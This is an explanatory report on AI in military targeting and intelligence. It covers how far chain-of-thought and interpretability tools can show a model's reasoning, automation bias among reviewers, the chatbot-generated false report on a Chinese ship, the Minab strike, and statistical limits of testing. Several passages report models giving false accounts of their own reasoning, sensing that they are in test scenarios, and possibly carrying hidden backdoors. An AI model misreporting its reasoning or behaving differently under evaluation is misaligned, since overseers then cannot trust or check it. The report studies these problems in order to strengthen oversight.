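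A model can also keep writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer from the internal values of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. Stopping the models at that point shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, it shortened the text by at most 30%, and more of the reasoning appeared to be genuine. The text changed direction almost exclusively in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted sharply.

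Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may reveal bad behaviour even if it doesn't describe the whole calculation. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If the pattern holds more widely, an analyst might learn from the reasoning that a captured letter contained a suspicious instruction, but not that the colonel's remark had determined the answer.

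Models' written reasoning may be growing less useful as evidence of how they reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A headquarters advised by a more capable model could therefore have a less informative record of its reasoning to check.

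### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model rather than what it writes, a field called interpretability. The basic unit is the neuron, a small step in the calculation that combines many inputs into one number, called its activation. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the images or texts that produce its highest activations and look for what they have in common.

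For years, many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate these concepts into cleaner units called features, then tested the features by changing them. When Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

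In 2025 Anthropic traced how features inside its Claude model combine to produce particular outputs. When asked for a rhyming couplet, Claude had the word "rabbit" active internally before it began the line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed the word, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it wrongly said it had used the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing even a short prompt took the researchers a few hours, while 20 people checking 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour would have only 72 seconds for each.

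The features proved less consistent and less specific than researchers had hoped. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the field's history, recounts that different teams produced different feature maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Lie detectors built from features generally did no better than simpler methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that by December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

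In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread early evidence such as the cat-and-car neuron, which detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. From these preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on choices such as how weak an activation can be and still count.

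The findings on image models may matter more for target recognition. Researchers found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After later design improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If other classifiers behave the same way, part of their opacity comes from design choices, and an army buying a classifier could ask for a more readable design.

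The reported progress comes partly from a change in what is being counted. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools and a different way of counting. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, makes a similar point about the comparison between 1.7% and 90%, which involves two different models.

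Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons match what the neurons do. AI agents studied neurons in a newer Qwen model and described each one in plain language. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. It is harder to tell a passage about Colorado from one about Utah. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture most, but not all, of what these neurons contribute, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine unrelated functions.

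Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons can act differently in combination. This gap matters most for sabotage, because if 3% of a million neurons remain unexplained, a backdoor could depend on any of those 30,000. Even knowing what every neuron does would not explain why the model produced a particular output.

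Anthropic's team has moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team now favours safety research likely to produce benefits within 6 to 18 months, including tools that translate internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. A language model receives the activations, a list of numbers, from one point in the calculation and writes a description of them. A second model tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so a description that leaves out important information lowers the score.

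The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a false detail could survive if it did little harm to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but refused on ethical grounds. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translated activity described a constructed scenario. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

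Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An army would need the developer's help to run them on a closed model, but it could try them on an open one, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained translators for several popular open models.

Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said in October 2024 that people would probably never be able to interpret the inside of a neural network, for fundamental reasons. He hoped instead to break the process that leads to an answer into parts that people can interpret. Cammarata's results are a reason to be less pessimistic about interpreting single neurons, but no one has yet shown that such results can be combined to fully explain one recommendation by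 a large model.

### Whether commanders and lawyers need reasons

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to do everything feasible to verify a target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. People who want explanations for a model's outputs argue that a commander can't make these judgements from a score alone. A commander given only "launcher, 91%" and an estimate of four civilians can't tell whether the classifier responded to tubes or to bare ground, or whether the software counted only people with phones.

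Lawyers also need to know a system's reasons before a war. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Test results show a reviewer how a system behaved under the test conditions. A reviewer who also knows that the classifier relies on bare ground can predict that it will fail in snow, even if nobody tested it there.

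After a mistaken strike, investigators need to know whether the cause was bad training data, an operator's error or a pattern the enemy had printed on a roof to fool the model, because each calls for a different remedy and a different party may be responsible. In the study *Trust but Verify*, US Air Force officer Perry (2026) calls language models "brilliant, but opaque" and asks who takes responsibility if a model's recommendation leads to strategic failure. In the article *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) lists AI's opacity among the reasons to keep human judgement in charge of planning.

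Others hold that tested reliability is enough. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Engineers ran steam engines long before they had a science of heat, as *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes. Armies trust dogs to find explosives without knowing exactly what the dogs smell.

Human judgement is opaque too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Perry suggests treating a language model like a junior lieutenant, whom a commander trusts on the basis of performance under pressure. Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself* adds that asking a model for an explanation produces text designed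 to sound like an explanation. The experiments with planted hints support that objection, at least when the model writes the explanation.

These comparisons are good arguments against demanding a perfect explanation, but they leave out some differences. A factory's steam engine did much the same work every day, and nobody was trying to make it fail. A classifier in war meets new terrain and an opponent, so its past record is a weaker guide to how it will perform. A lieutenant's hidden prejudice affects one officer's decisions, while a hidden flaw in a model affects every drone that carries a copy. Someone also checks the ground when a dog signals a bomb, and a model's output may not get a similar check.

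That last difference largely determines when reasons are necessary. The rule on verifying targets concerns evidence about the target, much of which can come from outside the model. If a classifier marks a launcher, an analyst can look at the picture or send another sensor, and may never need to know how the classifier reached its score. If a system ranks a man as a likely fighter because of his phone calls and changes of address, there may be no picture to confirm it. The score is then most of the evidence, and a commander who doesn't know what it is based on can't judge whether it should count as evidence. Explanations matter most for such judgements about people, and for forecasts that nobody can check in time. However, reviewers may trust a wrong output more when it comes with reasons.

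### Models that are readable by design

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models used in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation can't match the model in every case, because if it did, users could use the explanation in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

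Readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, which may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, was about as accurate. Rudin argues that many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

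Lavender's inputs, as journalists have described them, are of this kind. A readable version of the system might add two points for frequent changes of address and three for calls to a known fighter. A lawyer could see at once that the first rule would also raise the scores of families who had fled their homes, and could have it removed. The rules would still reflect any false suspicions in the records behind them. Readability also creates a military risk, because if the rules leaked, a fighter could lower his score by staying at one address.

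Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin and colleagues built a classifier called ProtoPNet that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. Given a picture of a launcher, it might show that the rear deck resembles the tubes in a certain training image. On photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and several ProtoPNets combined came close to the best models of the time. That loss means up to about 35 more mistakes per thousand pictures, so it is worth accepting only if the comparisons help analysts catch more mistakes than that.

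The comparisons can mislead as well. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that faint noise or ordinary image compression could make ProtoPNet treat image parts as similar when they looked quite different to a person. The similarities did drive the output, but a person could misread them as showing that the parts looked alike.

No one has built a readable model that writes and reasons as well as the leading language models. In 2023, Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed a partial substitute, in which the language model turns a question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. Suppose an officer asks how much fuel 30 lorries need for 120 kilometres. The program multiplies 30 by 120 and by 0.4 litres per kilometre, and returns 1,440 litres. The officer can't see why the model used 0.4, but can see the figure and correct it for a loaded lorry on a snowy road. The method works only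 for questions that can be written as a program, which excludes questions such as whether an enemy will defend a valley.

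## How errors pass human review

Armed forces usually guard against all four failures by having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. How well this works depends on how much time the reviewer has and what evidence they can see besides the output. During the war with Iran in 2026, US staff caught a false intelligence report shortly before an armed operation, but a mistaken target passed several reviews and led to the deaths of more than a hundred children.

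### The Chinese ship

The first case became public in September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

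Commanders treated the report as accurate. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". Officials examined the report more closely only after these preparations were under way, then discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage.

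CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial products, so the type of chatbot may matter little. Nobody has explained how the chatbot went wrong either. It may have invented the nuclear link or over-interpreted an ambiguous entry. A manifest that lists vacuum pumps, for example, could describe parts for a food factory or for uranium enrichment.

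Accounts of the CNN story also differ on who assembled the evidence. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot combined classified intercepts with open sources, while The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it both. If the analyst chose the documents, a colleague could have reread them in a few minutes, but if the chatbot chose them, the colleague would first have had to find out which ones it had used.

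People did stop the operation, which is evidence in favour of human review. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with catching the mistake, but no account explains what prompted them to look again. If a routine check caught the error, the review process worked, though late, but the next false report may get through if the catch depended on someone happening to become suspicious. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies but gave no number. All the sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

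### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

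The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence put up between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the compound. The New York Times (2026) found that satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as a military target when the agency passed the listing to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

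An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The US military therefore had the information that would have saved the school, but stored it where the people choosing targets would not see it.

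The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the target, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. An extra reviewer adds little when everyone relies on the same wrong database entry.

Other safeguards failed. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not look at the site. Target vetting, a military procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone used it here. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military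 hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

AI's role is much less certain. Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, but no public account shows that a model mistook the school for a base, and the false label was years old. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, because some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

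CNN reported that commanders ignored warnings on the screen, while Bloomberg reported that staff trusted the software to warn them. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true of different people or programs. The Pentagon's own report might settle the matter, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misplaced a Yugoslav arms agency on the map, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. The volume was greater by 2026, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and planners had only days to assess them. AI helped make that pace possible, which left less time to question any one record.

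The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. By early July, it had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to Cohen's sources. A US official responded that the separate investigation replaced that review. Central Command restricted investigators' findings from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used those findings.

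### Lavender and the 20-second check

Public accounts of Minab describe several layers of review, but reports about Israel's Lavender ranking system describe hardly any. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. They also said the army approved wide use of its lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

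At that speed, ten officers could get through all 37,000 names in 21 hours. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people listed would not have been militants. Checking for sex would remove any women among them but none of the men, so the review could catch only the most obvious errors. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake. No one has published the standard staff used to judge the sample, and the same suspicions may have shaped both the list and the sample check.

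The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The rules may well require such an examination, but Abraham's sources described what some officers did in practice, and outsiders don't have the records needed to settle the dispute.

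### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads them to miss problems when the machine does not flag them, and to follow wrong recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though the gauges were correct. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, staff who waited for Maven to flag old records made the same mistake as the students who missed unreported events.

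*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the best-known study in a military setting, tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The adviser's stated competence also varied. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A brief introduction to AI could therefore make a sceptical officer trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

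Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with 558 people in all. Participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

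AI advice can also sway people in military training, though members of the public may be easier to sway. In 2025 Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who had to weigh an attack against the risk to civilians. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI adviser and with a cautious one. The advice influenced their decisions in the difficult cases. They also felt less responsible for the outcome when either AI system was involved, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the operator's sense of responsibility.

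Public experiments with trained intelligence analysts are scarce, so doctors are the closest substitute. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell much less, but still sharply, from 82% to 46%.

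Errors pass human review partly because they are harder to notice when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images, similar to X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, they would miss 35 errors from a system that makes 500 in 1,000 recommendations, and 3 from a better system that makes 10. The better system would still be much safer, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors, and after a long run of correct outputs they may stop looking for them.

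### Haste, format and lost sources

Time pressure makes it harder to depart from a first suggestion. In a 2022 study, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict students' grades with help from an AI system. With more time, they were more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. The stakes were low, but military crews have also had to decide quickly in combat. In 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and a British inquiry found that the US Army trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system.

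Many analysts can choose how fast they work, though a missile crew may not be able to. But several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce and share reports quickly. A faster warning can also reduce the time for the discussion that should follow it. RSIS (2026) raises this concern about the Taiwan Strait and the Korean peninsula. If software saves three hours and a headquarters acts three hours sooner, its staff have no extra time for checking.

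A polished format has its own effect on judgement. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read language models' standard explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the ship case, the second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the claim look as if it had gone through normal checks. Readers of intelligence reports have good reason to trust that appearance, because a person once had to do the work that produced it.

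Reformatting can also remove the information a reviewer needs most, such as who first made a claim and when. Suppose that 3% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. About 30 of every 1,000 one-year-old records will be wrong, compared with about 190 of every 1,000 records based on seven-year-old images, the reported age of the imagery for Minab. On a map that shows every target with the same symbol, the two sets look identical. An officer who sees the date can have the old records rechecked first.

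### Making review harder to fool

The most direct remedy is to check the system's output against evidence that does not depend on that system. For the ship, a second analyst could have read the manifest without seeing the chatbot's answer. For the school, a current satellite image would probably have been enough. Some targeting experts also suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, and since the strike Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Such tools could have caught the error at Minab if they had access to newer data, but they could also give reviewers another reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

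Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's is a precaution that takes little effort. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. But Holbrook's participants also chose first, and most still deferred to the machine. The first judgement is therefore more useful if the software saves it and sends any disagreement to another person.

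Labels on AI-generated content would have shown commanders at once how the ship report was produced, but a general label may change little. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Labels changed who readers thought had written the text, but not how much it persuaded them. If analysts use AI to format every report, every report will carry an "AI-assisted" label, and readers won't be able to tell which ones contain claims from a model. A more useful label would mark each claim that came from a model and link it to its source document. US intelligence agencies already require source references in finished reports, so this would mostly extend an existing rule.

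Training has a mixed record. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. The experiment had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it. Practice on real errors may work better than lectures. Airport security services project false images of weapons onto luggage scans to keep screeners alert. An army could similarly insert known mistakes into its review queue, provided that software removes them before anyone can act on them. The army could also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch this way.

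None of these measures works if reviewers have only seconds for each target. A headquarters can calculate how many targets it can check properly. If a careful check takes two hours, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day can complete 120 a day, and 1,000 targets will take more than eight days. Commanders can then hire more reviewers, strike fewer targets or knowingly accept weaker checks. Slowing the tempo has military drawbacks, because a mobile launcher may drive away during the check and an opening attack loses surprise if it is spread over a week. Delay matters less for targets such as the building in Minab, which had stood in the same place for years, or a cargo ship, which takes days to cross an ocean.

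### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and engage targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The directive does not cover software that ranks targets for an officer, because that software does not fire weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that this exemption assumes human judgement remains intact, although the software has already narrowed the choices before a person sees them. The experiments on automation bias support their argument.

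The law of war and the ordinary procedures for approving targets apply whether a person or a program proposed the target. But there is no duty specific to the software, such as a duty to measure its error rate or to show that reviewers notice its mistakes. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation.

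In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption and remove bureaucratic barriers. Also in 2026, the administration revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order that had led to minimum safeguards for high-risk uses of AI in national security. However, the defence law for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Draft bills in both houses would force the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report. The report might reveal what went wrong, but the bills would not set rules for the software.

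Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support systems, require legal reviews of them and name one accountable person for each engagement. They would also have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. At Minab, people did review the target at several stages, and requiring another signature would not have saved the school, though requiring a recent image of the building might have.

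## What testing can show before a system is fielded

Because reviewers miss errors, an army needs to know how often a system makes them before anyone relies on it. A test can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but establishing a low limit takes a great many trials. The limit also holds only for the model and conditions that the army tested.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a classifier labels n pictures and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

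p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Most published tests are far smaller. WARBENCH, for instance, has 136 scenarios, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of 2.2%.

Good systems can also fail to meet the rule. A classifier that fails on average once in 100,000 pictures, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

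The assumption testers break most easily is that trials are independent. A drone that films one parked lorry for 20 minutes at 25 frames a second collects 30,000 frames, but they amount to little more than one trial. Testing several systems and choosing one that passes also makes the calculation invalid. Suppose a contractor trains 20 classifiers that each fail on average once in 10,000 pictures, and submits whichever gets through a test of 30,000 independent pictures without an error. Each classifier has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

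Small tests can also mislead about systems that fail often. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 cases from xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1% of them on a single try. In repeated random draws of ten cases, its score usually fell between 3.3% and 43.3%.

### Errors over many steps

An agent that reads reports, extracts positions, converts coordinates and updates a map may take 20 steps to finish one task. If each step is 98% reliable and one error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds

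0.98²⁰ = 67%

of the time. For the whole task to be 98% reliable, each step must be about 99.9% reliable.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives an example from industrial inspection. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of image patches and a large item needs 30 patches, the chance of at least one error per item is 78.5%, assuming errors are independent. If most errors come from a few badly lit items, far fewer items are affected. An agent may also notice an error and correct it at a later step.

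Testing the whole task is therefore better than multiplying reliability figures for its parts, and it can take fewer trials. Showing that a single step fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while showing that the complete task is 98% reliable takes about 150.

### Why a second model is a weak check

If a model and a second model that checks it are each wrong on 8% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of questions. But two copies of one model have the same weights, so the second repeats every error that doesn't come from the random choice of words. Training the copy separately helps only a little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured how often they were wrong on the same questions. Two small judges that differed only in the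 random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

Buying from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. At an error rate of 8%, two such models would both be wrong on about 4.9% of questions, so the second would miss roughly 60% of the first one's errors. Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges,

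n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ their average error correlation. For these three models ρ is 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent ones.

More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this among hundreds of models, even after allowing for developer and size. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

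A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models answered correctly. The vote did worse partly because models shared errors and partly because weak models outvoted strong ones.

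Human programmers also make overlapping mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

An army can at least choose a reviewing model by measuring which errors it shares with the first model. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a reviewer of this kind would wrongly dispute about 30 of every 100 answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried a measure that needs no marked answers, using a file-compression program to compare the patterns in texts by 38 models. Even the pairs with the least similar patterns agreed on wrong answers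 more often than chance predicts, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. The relation between similarity and shared errors was modest.

### Conditions, opponents and updates

The 3/n rule applies to new cases only if they resemble the tested ones. Suppose a classifier fails once in 10,000 pictures of open ground and once in 100 pictures of snow, and 1 test picture in 1,000 shows snow. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,000. A test of 30,000 pictures would include about 30 with snow, and the classifier would have a 74% chance of getting all the snow pictures right. In a snow-covered valley, it would then fail about 90 times as often as its overall rate. Something similar happened to the Air Force classifier that was right 25% of the time after a change of sensor. Testing each condition separately would expose the problem, but would require thousands of trials for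 every combination of terrain, season and sensor.

A detector's average failure rate is nearly irrelevant when an opponent is trying to fool it. A detector that misses 1 vehicle in 10,000 may miss every launcher that carries a printed pattern, so the failure rate on the vehicles that matter could rise from 0.01% to 100%. An army can hire people to attack its own system, and any successful attack is valuable evidence. But if they fail for a month, that doesn't establish a limit on what a better-funded enemy might find. Certified robustness covers every possible attack that changes the image by less than a set amount, but that amount is much smaller than the change a printed sheet makes.

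Testing must start again after each update, because the earlier trials were of a model no longer in use. If a supplier changes a classifier every month, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each version would take 1,000 trials a day without a failure. This is feasible for software that labels stored pictures, since a computer can rerun the whole set overnight. But developers who see the results each month gradually fit their models to that set, and test flights over real vehicles cost more to repeat. An army that has its detectors retrained overnight, as US forces did in Ukraine, has no time for a long trial. With a language model, an army can ask the supplier to keep one version unchanged, but it would then miss later improvements.

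### Best and dependable performance

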